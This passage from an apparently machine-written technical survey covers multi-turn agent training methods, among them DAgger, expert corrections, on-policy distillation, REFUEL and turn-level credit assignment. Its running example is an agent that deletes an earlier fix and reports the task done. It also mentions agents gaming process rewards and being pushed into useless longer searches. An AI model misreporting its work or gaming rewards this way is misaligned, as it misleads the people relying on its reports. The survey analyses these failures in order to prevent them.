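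A separate measurement supports the covariate shift explanation. The team let each 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and calculated its average per-token KL divergence from the teacher. SFT first lowered the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further SFT raised it to 0.126, so the student was moving away from the teacher in situations it had created itself. Under DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10. The size gap between student and teacher may also matter, because Foster and colleagues' case for plain imitation assumes that the student can reproduce the expert's decisions.

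The evidence that DAgger makes agents more coherent is weaker. When Claude Opus 4.7 classified the 4B students' failures, repetitive loops made up 44% of the cases in which the distilled student never submitted a patch, compared with 23% for the student trained with DAgger. But these percentages correspond to only about seven and ten traces, respectively.

The teacher also took most of the turns. The team set $\beta$ to 1 in the first round of training, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. Even at 0.6, the chance that the student takes all of the next six turns is $0.4^6$, or about 0.4%. Loops that take the student several turns to enter would therefore rarely appear in the training data, although the student takes every turn once it is in use.

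### An expert takes over partway

Another way to expose the student's mistakes is to let it work alone for longer. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, had the student start each trace and switched to the expert at a random turn, up to turn 30. The harness rewrote the earlier turns in the expert's usual format, with no indication that another model had produced them. In one trace, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the task.

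Because the expert finishes the task, unit tests can check the result. The team kept only traces that passed all their tests. The student still learned by imitation, training only on the expert's turns in those traces.

The students were Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both had already trained on traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert for the larger student. The smaller student's expert was an open 32-billion-parameter model. For the larger student, the results on SWE-bench Verified were:

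| Additional training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert traces | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected traces and 961 full expert traces | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected traces and 2,000 full expert traces | 40.0% |

The even mixture of corrected and full expert traces beat the 3,000 expert traces with about a third less data. The 32B student solved 23 more of the 500 tasks with the mixture than with 2,000 full expert traces, a relative gain of 13%. The 7B student gained 14% over plain imitation. As with DAgger, the 32B gain is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so the agreement between the two studies is more persuasive than either result alone. In early tests, mixing the two kinds of trace also worked better than using either kind alone.

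The agent needs to see its own mistakes in the history, but it should learn its next action from a better source. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32B student on its own whole traces, its performance fell sharply, even though every trace had passed its tests. The 7B student gained little or nothing. Training on the student's turns within the corrected traces also reduced the 32B student's score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all of the benefit.

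The experts' turns also needed checking, because traces that passed their unit tests could still be repetitive. A simple filter removed any passing trace that contained the same action three times in a row or 20 consecutive commands to read files. It removed 3.6% of the samples for the larger student and 8.5% for the smaller one. Without the filter, the larger student scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%. The smaller student scored 11% instead of 17% on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, where it had scored 13.3% before this training.

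Since the loss excluded the student's turns, the harmful examples were presumably in the expert's turns. The expert may have got into loops of its own or continued loops the student started. The second case would be like self-conditioning, but with another model's mistakes.

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how student and expert histories drift apart. They converted each history into a vector of numbers representing its content and compared the two sets turn by turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, although the students had trained on that expert's traces. Later takeovers should therefore teach the student more. Three equal training sets gave 31.0% for takeovers at turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. These results are in the expected order, but the lowest and highest differ by only eight tasks.

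The additional training did not clearly reduce loops. They accounted for 58% of the failures to submit a patch before that training, 54% in the best model and 50% after training on full expert traces alone. The corrections evidently helped the student solve more tasks, but not by making it much better at escaping loops.

A related method is useful when each test takes a long time to run. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student model to write testbenches, which are programs that exercise a hardware design in simulation. Industrial simulations can take minutes or hours. The student writes several drafts, the simulator measures how much of the design each one exercises (its coverage), and the teacher repairs the worst. Training keeps the repair that improves coverage most. In later stages, the student also repairs its own drafts.

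The resulting model passed 69.2% of the benchmark, compared with 63.9% for its teacher. Selecting repairs by measured improvement can let the student exceed the teacher's average performance. But the training traces have only two steps, and each new draft depends only on the current file and its latest test result. The study shows that training on the student's failures is useful, but it doesn't test whether the student can keep to a long plan.

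### A teacher grades the student's own words

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole trace and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens. The credit for a token $a$ after history $s$ is

$$\log \pi_e(a\mid s)-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Suppose the student chooses a token that starts to delete the invoicing check. The student gave that token probability 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.01. The credit is $\ln(0.01/0.5)$, or about −3.9, so training makes the token less likely. The average credit over the student's choices is the negative of the KL divergence from the student to the teacher.

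This method is attractive because it gives more feedback than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. In reinforcement learning, the reward shows only that the answer is wrong, not whether the student got the order of operations wrong or miscalculated. Grading each token can show where the student departed from the teacher. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that, according to the company, the method matches reinforcement learning with about 10% of the computing. That comparison used competition mathematics, where each attempt is a single reply.

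On-policy distillation is harder with long agent traces because, if the student goes wrong at turn 5, the teacher still grades everything that follows, however pointless. In the study by Li, Qiang and colleagues, the distilled 4B student reached only 13% on the 100-task subset after 3,000 training samples, against 20% for DAgger. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of a paper on the method's failures, also describes the token-level estimate as brittle over long horizons.

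Weighting every token equally also gives long turns too much influence. A 900-token turn spent looking for slow code counts nine times as much as a 100-token turn that deletes the check. *TurnOPD* (2026) gradually shifts the weighting so that turns count more equally, and it also adjusts how far the student's attempts run. It reports better accuracy for the time spent than the standard method on household tasks, simulated shopping and multi-step searches.

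Distillation also stops helping once the student is about as good as the teacher. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) found in *ATOD* that distillation improves agents quickly at first and then levels off. They combine it with reinforcement learning, which can take the student beyond the teacher, and give more weight to turns where the two models disagree or are uncertain.

Grading requires the teacher's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. DAgger and expert corrections need only the teacher's text.

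### A score for the whole conversation

REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs no expert. A reward model scores each finished conversation, so this is RLHF over many turns. One training example takes four steps:

1. The current policy holds a conversation of up to five turns with a user, and the program picks one turn at random.
2. The program goes back to the history just before that turn, and the policy writes a second reply to it.
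3. The policy and the user continue from the second reply to the end, which gives two finished conversations with the same beginning.
4. The reward model scores both, and training adjusts the relative probability of the two replies to fit the difference in score.

Let $s$ be the shared history, $y$ and $y'$ the two replies, and $R$ and $R'$ the scores of the finished conversations. The loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

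where $\pi_t$ is the policy that held the conversations, $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\eta$ sets how far it moves in one round.

The formula follows from the same derivation as DPO's, with $\pi_t$ as the reference model, $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, and $Q$, the expected final score after a given reply, in place of the reward. $Q$ can't be observed directly, so REFUEL uses the score of one finished conversation, which equals $Q$ on average.

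In the example of the user who asks for a faster report when there are two reports, reply $y$ asks which one, and $y'$ guesses. Suppose the conversation ends with a score of 0.9 after the question and 0.3 after the guess, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Before training, $\pi$ and $\pi_t$ are the same, so the loss is $(0-0.6)^2 = 0.36$. If an update raises the log-probability of the question by 0.1 and lowers that of the guess by 0.1, the loss falls to $(0.2/0.5-0.6)^2=0.04$. The loss reaches zero when the log-probability of the question has risen by 0.3 relative to that of the guess, which multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

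One pair can mislead because a guess is sometimes lucky. If a second pair from the same history scored 0.4 for the question and 0.8 for the guess, the best fit to both pairs would be their average score difference of 0.1, and the log-probability difference would be only 0.05. With enough pairs, the policy learns which reply leads to better conversations on average, even if a rater comparing only the two replies would have chosen the guess.

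Gao and colleagues prove that, after $T$ rounds with a suitable $\eta$, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{H}{\sqrt T}+H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\epsilon}\right).$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $H$ is the number of turns, $\epsilon$ is a limit on the average squared error of the fit, and $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison. $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ and the current policy reach the same history, and $C_y$ is the corresponding ratio for replies. The coverage assumption is that both ratios are finite.

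If the comparison policy asks a question 20% of the time in some situation and the current policy asks 0.1% of the time, $C_y$ is at least 200. If the current policy never asks, $C_y$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. REFUEL can only compare replies that the policy produces, so a model whose outputs have already narrowed may never try the reply it needs to learn. The proof also starts from a uniformly random policy, while the experiments started from a chat model and ran for two rounds, so the theorem doesn't predict how large the measured gains should be.

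In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with DPO and REBEL, a single-turn method based on the same kind of regression, by win rate against the starting model:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last reply, stored conversations | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| DPO, any turn, stored histories | 57.4% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
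| DPO, last reply, own histories | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| REBEL, any turn, stored histories | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| REBEL, last reply, own histories | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

REFUEL did no better than the others at the start, but it had the highest win rate from turn 3 onward. Its lead over REBEL with the model's own histories was nearly five points at turns 3 and 4, but less than one at turn 5. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the benefit of training every turn is less certain than that of using the model's own histories.

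REFUEL optimised the same learned preference score as the other runs, so training on such a score doesn't have to make later turns worse. This is evidence against the claim that RLHF always reduces coherence, at least in five-turn conversations.

The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the user in both training and testing, so REFUEL may have adapted to that model's behavior. The second experiment replaced the simulated user with questions fixed in advance, which didn't depend on the trained model's answers. REFUEL won 79.6% and 82.8% of comparisons on two datasets, while the best REBEL runs won 73.4% and 80.2%. Neither experiment shows how the method works with real people.

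### The model as its own teacher

A model that does well when it gets all the information at once can teach itself to do better when the information arrives gradually. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used this method to reduce the decline in performance that Laban and Hayashi had measured.

Their method has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until it has enough information. The target for the final answer is a correct solution that the model itself wrote after seeing all the details in one message.

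In the second stage, the student has a conversation and writes its own intermediate replies. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that reads all the same details in a single message. Training brings the student's probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the teacher's, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. This stage doesn't train the intermediate replies directly, but the student reads them when it writes the final answer. Neither stage uses human feedback or reward.

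The team trained five models on grade-school mathematics problems. The last column divides the trained model's accuracy with gradual details by the original model's accuracy with all details at once:

| Model | Gradual, before | Gradual, after | All at once, before | Share attained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 100% |
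| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 92% |

The most informative result comes from testing Llama 3.1 8B with parts of the method removed. The first stage alone reached 55.6%. Adding the second stage with fixed intermediate replies raised this to 60.0%, and having the student write those replies instead raised it to 71.7%. The student's own replies account for 11.7 of the 27 points gained. By contrast, ordinary distillation from the 8B Llama model to the 3B one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 39.2% to 30.7%.

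Training alone closed at least three quarters of the gap in every model here, which is also evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone can't close it.

The method uses outside models to prepare its data. GPT-4o divided the problems into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini wrote and checked the requests for missing details, but neither wrote a final answer. The method lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 60.2% to 52.6% when all details came in one message. The larger models' accuracy changed by at most 4.4 points.

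The tests used about 100 problems, with ten simulated conversations for each. The simulated user normally cooperated and never changed the goal. In a small additional test, the user gave false values and later corrected them, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy stayed similar. For database queries and software tools, the method also needed a short round of SFT with 45 to 201 examples. That round taught the required output format too, so some of the improvement on these tasks is unrelated to multi-turn conversation.

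The invoicing agent received its full instructions at the start, so the method wouldn't apply directly. It might work if the teacher could read a short, accurate summary of the task and the test results while the student read the full 39-turn history. But someone would have to show that the summary included everything the next action depended on.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with a simpler case, in which a model reviews its own answer without needing another model to point out the mistake. Its method, SCoRe, trains the model with reinforcement learning over two attempts at the same problem, using an automatic check of the answers as the reward.

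On a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The bigger change was that it spoiled fewer correct first answers, with such cases falling from 15.8% to 1.4%. This is the closest result to the invoicing failure.

The study also trained a model by SFT on pairs of first and second answers. That model was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but worse than the base model at correcting programs it had written itself. Repairing mistakes in a dataset is evidently a different skill from repairing one's own. Making two attempts at a short problem is also very different from completing a 44-turn task, in which the agent also has to notice when a review is needed.

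### What each method costs and requires

| Method | What it needs | Who writes the history | Return to a saved state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An expert action at every turn | Student and expert | No |
| Expert corrections | An expert who finishes the task, and a test | Student, then expert | No |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's token probabilities | Student | No |
| REFUEL | A score for each conversation | Student | Yes |
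| *Found in Conversation* | A complete version of the task in one message | Student | No |
| SCoRe | A check on both answers | Student | No |

When the expert is a model, DAgger need not require many more expert responses than SFT. If a trace has 40 turns, five rounds of 512 traces require about 100,000 teacher responses. Generating teacher traces for all 2,338 SWE-Gym training tasks would require about 94,000 responses, and most of those traces failed their tests. Human experts would be too expensive for most developers, since labeling 100,000 actions at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours.

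The less often the expert succeeds, the more attempts each usable correction takes. In Lauffer and colleagues' first set of problems for the 32B student, 62.3% of corrected traces solved the task, so each usable trace required about 1.6 attempts. In a harder set, only 12% did, so each required more than eight. The method therefore needs the most attempts on the difficult tasks where a weak student most needs help.

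REFUEL doesn't need the expert, but it has to run the task twice from the same point. In a chat, this only means giving the model the earlier text again. A coding agent would also need a copy of its files and running programs from that moment. A developer can arrange this in an isolated test environment, but can't unsend an email or undo a purchase. Each comparison also takes many turns when the task is long. In a 44-turn task, comparing one pair of actions at a randomly chosen turn would take about 67 turns on average.

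Even when the student writes the whole history, that history covers only its current behavior. Training changes that behavior, so the student may later make different mistakes. DAgger and REFUEL therefore collect new traces after each round. Lauffer and colleagues collected their corrected traces in advance and acknowledge that these become less representative as the student learns. They suggest generating new ones between rounds of training, which would require using the expert again each time.

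## Rewarding whole traces and crediting the right steps

REFUEL compares two replies by running the rest of the conversation twice from the same point. Most agent training has only one final result per attempt, and the algorithm has to use it to credit every step. As traces get longer, that result becomes weaker evidence about any single step.

### One result for 50 steps

Suppose the invoicing task takes 50 steps and the agent's only mistake is deleting the check at step 40, which it does half the time. GRPO samples four attempts. Two keep the check and get a reward of 1, and two delete it and get 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the credit, usually called the advantage, is +1 for a passing attempt and −1 for a failing one. All 50 steps of a failed attempt get −1, so adding the check at step 12 is penalized as much as deleting it at step 40.

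This evens out over many attempts, because sound steps also occur in passing attempts, where they get +1, while the deletion always gets −1. But the updates are noisy. Suppose each of the other 49 steps offers two equally good options and the agent picks at random. After $n$ attempts, the push against deletion is proportional to $n$, and the random pushes on the other steps have a combined size proportional to $\sqrt{49n}$. The two are equal at $n=49$. For a 200-step trace with the same single flaw, they are equal only at $n=199$. In a real network the steps also share weights, so noise from harmless steps can change what the agent does at step 40.

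*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that methods without a value model, such as GRPO, handle this noise badly. In the example, the group average of 0.5 is a fair forecast at step 1. By step 41 of a failing attempt, the check is gone and the right forecast is 0, but GRPO still penalizes steps 41 to 50 because the result fell short of 0.5. The paper also states that the variance of the final return can grow exponentially with length. This could be true of rewards that accumulate, but not of a single pass/fail result, whose variance never exceeds 0.25.

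Long tasks can also leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because it compares rewards within a group of attempts, and those rewards are all the same if every attempt fails. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, a group of four attempts contains both successes and failures 85% of the time on 10-step tasks, 27% on 50-step tasks, and 2% on 100-step tasks.

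### Judging a long trace

People who supply the reward have to find a mistake before they can penalise it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trace with 98 agent actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A rater who skims the trace could easily miss both.

A reward model trained on short replies is also poorly prepared to score long traces, which are unlike anything in its training data. The invoicing trace ends with a clear report that both jobs are done, but step 40 removed what step 12 had added. To score the trace correctly, the reward model would have to detect that removal, and comparisons of single replies don't train it to do so.

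The evidence that this happens is indirect. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied usually missed their own errors, which suggests that language models overlook mistakes in traces. People misjudge steps too. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) set rewards by intuition for each kind of turn in an airline customer-service task. They gave a small positive reward to database changes that weren't part of the reference solution, and later found that 98.5% of those changes occurred in failed attempts. However, they were scoring categories of action rather than whole traces.

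Unreliable judgements weaken preference training. If raters choose the better of two replies 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that reply a reward lead of $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. If they choose the better of two long traces only 60% of the time, the lead shrinks to 0.4, and the KL penalty can more easily outweigh it. Detecting the raters' preference would also take about 190 comparisons instead of 10, at the usual significance level and an 80% chance of detection. An experimenter could measure raters' real accuracy by giving them pairs of traces that differ only in whether the agent deletes the check, and varying the length from 10 to 200 steps.

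### Preferences over whole conversations

Shani and colleagues (2024) extended RLHF by having the judge compare two complete conversations, so that it sees what each reply led to. In the earlier example of the user who wants one of two reports, guessing led to success in 75% of conversations and asking in 95%. If the judge compares one finished conversation of each kind and only one of them succeeded, the one with the question wins 86% of the time.

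This corrects the training goal while still deriving it from human preferences. It doesn't solve credit assignment, because the same judgement still applies to every turn. It is also inefficient, because both conversations in the example have the same outcome in 72.5% of pairs, so most comparisons give no information about whether asking is better than guessing.

### Credit for single turns

The ideal credit for an action is the change it makes to the expected result:

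$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the chance of success before the agent chooses and $Q$ is the chance after it chooses. In the 50-step example, $V$ is 0.5 just before step 40 and $Q$ is 0 after the agent chooses the deletion, so the deletion gets −0.5. Every other step gets 0, including those after the deletion, which no longer affect the outcome.

Turn-level methods try to approximate this. Multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO), which Modecrua and colleagues used, adds rewards for individual turns to the final result. For attempt $i$ at turn $k$ of $K$, the credit is

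$$A_{i,k}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\frac{r_{i,l}-\mu_{r_l}}{\sigma_{r_l}+\epsilon}+\frac{o_i-\mu_o}{\sigma_o+\epsilon}$$

where $r_{i,l}$ is the reward at turn $l$, $o_i$ is the final outcome, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are averages and standard deviations over the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an automatic check gives −1 for deleting the line at step 40 and 0 for every other action. Two attempts delete it and two don't, so the turn-level term at step 40 is −1 for the failing attempts. The outcome term is also −1. The steps of a failing attempt then get:

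| Steps | Ideal credit | GRPO | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 40 (deletes the check) | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 41 to 50 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

MT-GRPO penalizes the steps after the deletion less than the deletion itself, but it penalizes the 39 steps before it just as much as the deletion. Each step's credit includes the rewards from all later turns because an early action may have caused a later mistake, but the formula doesn't measure whether it did. The penalty on the early steps again cancels out over many attempts, but a turn-level reward alone doesn't isolate the fatal step.

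GiGPO, a method from 2025, compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. If all four attempts had identical files before step 40, and the two that deleted the check failed while the two that kept it succeeded, deleting would get a step-level credit of −1 and keeping would get +1. GiGPO adds this to the credit for the whole trace. With equal weights, the deletion gets −2, while a step in the same failed attempt whose state no other attempt reached gets only the whole-trace credit of −1. The method needs no extra labels or saved states.

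The method relies on different attempts reaching the same state. They often do in a simulated household with a few rooms, but two coding agents will rarely have exactly the same files after 39 steps. Even agents with matching files may have different histories. If one has read the failing test and the other hasn't, treating their states as the same could credit a later action with the benefit of having read the test.

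SWEET-RL (2025) instead trains a critic, a model that scores each turn, using information the agent doesn't have. For the invoicing task, the critic could use a hidden test for empty orders to penalise the deletion as soon as it happened. The agent doesn't need the critic after training. This method works even if no two attempts share a state, but someone has to provide a reference answer. A critic given the bug's location may also, with hindsight, mark down a sensible test of another explanation, even though the agent couldn't have known that the test wouldn't find the bug.

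A process reward model scores each step of a trace, with or without a reference answer. Developers can train it on people's labels for individual steps, or on estimates made by continuing from each step several times and counting how many continuations pass. Running eight continuations from each step of a 50-step trace takes about 9,800 further steps, and the estimate for a step with a true success rate of 50% still has a standard error of 18 percentage points. If only one step is fatal, a binary search can find it by testing about six positions. Once trained, the model can score new traces with little compute, but as with any learned reward, the agent may learn to produce steps that score highly without helping the task.

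### When extra rewards do harm

Modecrua and colleagues tested how badly turn-level rewards can go wrong. Their agents handled simulated airline customers in Tau-Bench, where a task passes if the final database matches the correct one, so the reward came from an automatic check, not human feedback. The first reward scheme gave 1 for an exact match with an action in the reference solution, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for looking something up, 0.1 for other database changes, −0.1 for an error and −0.2 for a duplicate.

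Lookups were about equally common in passing and failing attempts (50.1% and 50.0%). After normalisation, a lookup gained only about 0.05 from its own reward, while failing attempts had an outcome term of about −0.87. The formula therefore discouraged lookups in failing attempts, although the designers had meant to encourage them.

The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave these results on 50 new tasks with four attempts each:

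| Training | Updates | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | 0 | 58.0% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 480 | 54.0% |
| MT-GRPO, sparse rewards | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, uncalibrated turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
| Uncalibrated rewards, with a weaker outcome term and discounting | 251 | 56.5% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | not listed | 69.5% |

The drop from 68% to 54% is the 14-percentage-point loss the study reports for uncalibrated rewards. Its analysis attributes 70% of that gap to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the sparse run. It attributes another 25% to training on uninformative turns and only 5% to a mismatch between the rewards and the direction of the credit, although the abstract gives that mismatch as the cause.

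Other results make even this division doubtful. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 62.0% with calibrated rewards and a higher learning rate, which is within the range of 59.1% to 66.7% for its runs at a lower rate. The number of updates also differed greatly between the runs. The smaller model's sparse run got much worse after 70 updates, so the larger model's sparse run may have scored well partly because it stopped at 60. By the MT-GRPO formula, training with only the final outcome should be identical to GRPO. If "sparse" meant the same for both models, the gap between 54% and 68% in the second and third rows must come from other settings. The experiment shows that adding reasonable-looking rewards doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it doesn't show that they lowered the score by 14 points.

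To calibrate the rewards, the team collected 5,952 attempts, measured how strongly each kind of turn correlated with success, and set its reward in proportion. The reward for lookups became 0, and the reward for unrequested database changes became −0.1. The team also corrected how actions were matched, since the matching had, for example, treated the number 123 and the text "123" as different. They say this removed 23.5% of false positives. The calibrated version scored 1.5 points higher than sparse rewards, a difference of three attempts in 200.

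In one task, the untrained small model took 56 turns, repeatedly summarised the same bookings and cancelled the wrong reservation. The trained one finished the task correctly in 28 turns. This looks like better coherence, but it is only one example.

Correlation with success is also a limited guide to which steps deserve credit. If the agent looks up the booking in every attempt, lookups don't correlate with success, even though no attempt could succeed without them. Giving lookups zero reward does no harm while the agent keeps doing them, but it won't stop the agent from doing them less often over time.

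Modecrua and colleagues cite another team's finding that outcome rewards alone worked better for web navigation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* gives a more mixed picture. It varied how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received a reward in simple text adventures, where it scored 0.29 before training:

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
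| 10.22 (completion only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, improved as rewards became more frequent. PPO did not improve at the middle frequency and improved most at the highest. The best frequency depends on the algorithm, so a result for one algorithm is weak evidence about another.

Normalisation can turn a tiny bonus into a strong incentive. Suppose four search attempts all fail, and their rewards differ only in their tool-call bonuses of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. GRPO then gives the attempt with the most calls a credit of +1.26, so the agent learns to search longer even though it found nothing. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training search agents, avoids this by giving a limited bonus for tool calls only when the answer earned some reward.

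Penalties for clear-cut faults are easier to get right. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) deducts 0.1 for a turn with an invalid tool call, and for a first turn with no tool call at all. Simple text matching detects both faults with very little computation. Such rules teach the agent to use its tools correctly, but they don't penalize it for deleting the invoicing check, because that is a valid tool call.

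### Choosing how long the training tasks are

Finer credit assignment doesn't help if the agent never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that their starting model could not solve at all. The model didn't start learning when they added rewards for progress or assigned credit more finely, but it did when they added easier versions of the task. Developers can make a task easier by shortening it.

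Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested the effect of task length separately from difficulty. They built tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning, so that only the number of actions differed. In Sudoku, for instance, they could leave more cells empty. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding successful attempts and assigning credit. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's summary of the study, *horizon length*. The training didn't involve human preferences, so the instability isn't specific to RLHF.

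The study shortened tasks by letting the agent take several actions in one turn, such as filling three Sudoku cells, and by dividing the goal into parts that a program can check separately, such as one 3×3 block. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports more stable training and better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. According to another summary, WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), letting the model decide how many actions to combine worked better than using a fixed number.

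Combining actions doesn't necessarily make an attempt more likely to succeed. If an agent's accuracy stays at 98% per cell, it fills all 30 cells correctly 55% of the time, whether it takes 30 turns or ten turns of three cells. But with ten turns, the credit for each decision includes noise from only nine others, rather than 29. The agent also spends less time reading its own past output, which could reduce self-conditioning.

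Dividing the goal is riskier. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs cases in which learning from shortened stretches of stored data can't find the best policy, even with unlimited data and a fully visible environment, because a decision has effects beyond the stretch. The invoicing task is such a case if training rewards the bug fix when it is done and then rewards only speed. By step 40, the agent has already collected its reward for the check, so deleting the check doesn't lower its reward. Rerunning the earlier tests at every later stage would penalize the deletion.

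Kim, Cho and colleagues also found that models trained on shortened tasks did better on longer tasks they hadn't seen, which they call horizon generalization. WisPaper gives the example of training on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and then solving puzzles with 45. Higher accuracy per step would explain this. Under the constant-rate model, an agent that completes 80% of 30-step tasks should complete 72% of 45-step tasks.

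That result may not extend much further. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model of the same size by SFT on four-step workflows. In each of five training runs, the model learned to complete all of them. But it completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with 16 steps. Earlier mistakes did not fully explain these failures. Even when given a correct history, the model chose the right next action only 69% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50% on 16-step tasks.

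The two studies used different training methods. The workflows also became more complex as they got longer, because more files and results piled up, whereas a longer Sudoku puzzle applies the same rules to more cells. Short training tasks can make each step more reliable, but they can't teach an agent to handle a kind of history it never saw. For example, the invoicing agent has to remember at step 40 why it added a line at step 12, which four-step tasks never require.

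A compromise is to start with short attempts and lengthen them as the agent improves. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this for research agents that work with text and images, gradually raising the limit to 75 turns of tool use. When a comparison run used on-policy distillation with a 75-turn limit from the start, its results on held-out tasks were at first close to those of a 25-turn run, but then declined even though the training loss kept falling. An agent that can't search yet mostly uses the extra turns to extend failed attempts.

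The right final limit depends on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a longer fixed limit improved GRPO's results on AppWorld, where agents work across several apps, but worsened them and made training unstable on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. The paper's method, which adjusts the limit during training, had the best results on both benchmarks with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and used about 25% fewer tokens per update than GRPO midway through training.

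Training on long traces can teach an agent to undo good work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on traces of different lengths, labelled from 4K to 16K. The 16K agent recovered best on tasks that required it to react to problems. But on a simple web-scraping task, it often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue, and then broke the script or got stuck making repeated corrections. On another easy task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of interaction, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 rounds.

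A difference of two successes in eight attempts is weak evidence, but the web-scraping failures closely resemble the coherence collapse that the earlier study of coding agents found. The 16K agent had learned to keep working but not when to stop. Training on a mix of short and long tasks, with a reward that falls if the agent spoils a correct result, would address this more directly than changing the length.

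### Rewarding a model for holding back

Sometimes the best action is not to answer yet. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for holding back and gradually lengthened the training conversations. As in Laban and Hayashi's work, a user reveals a mathematics or programming problem piece by piece, and the model writes all the replies itself. If the user reveals everything, the model earns 1 if its final answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. If the user never reveals some pieces, the model earns 1 only if its final reply contains the word "Abstain".

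This changes whether guessing is worthwhile. The model doesn't know which turn will be the last, so with only an accuracy reward, guessing at every turn has no direct penalty and might earn a point. If the model thinks there is a 70% chance that the conversation will end with something missing, abstaining now earns 0.7 on average, and answering earns at most 0.3.

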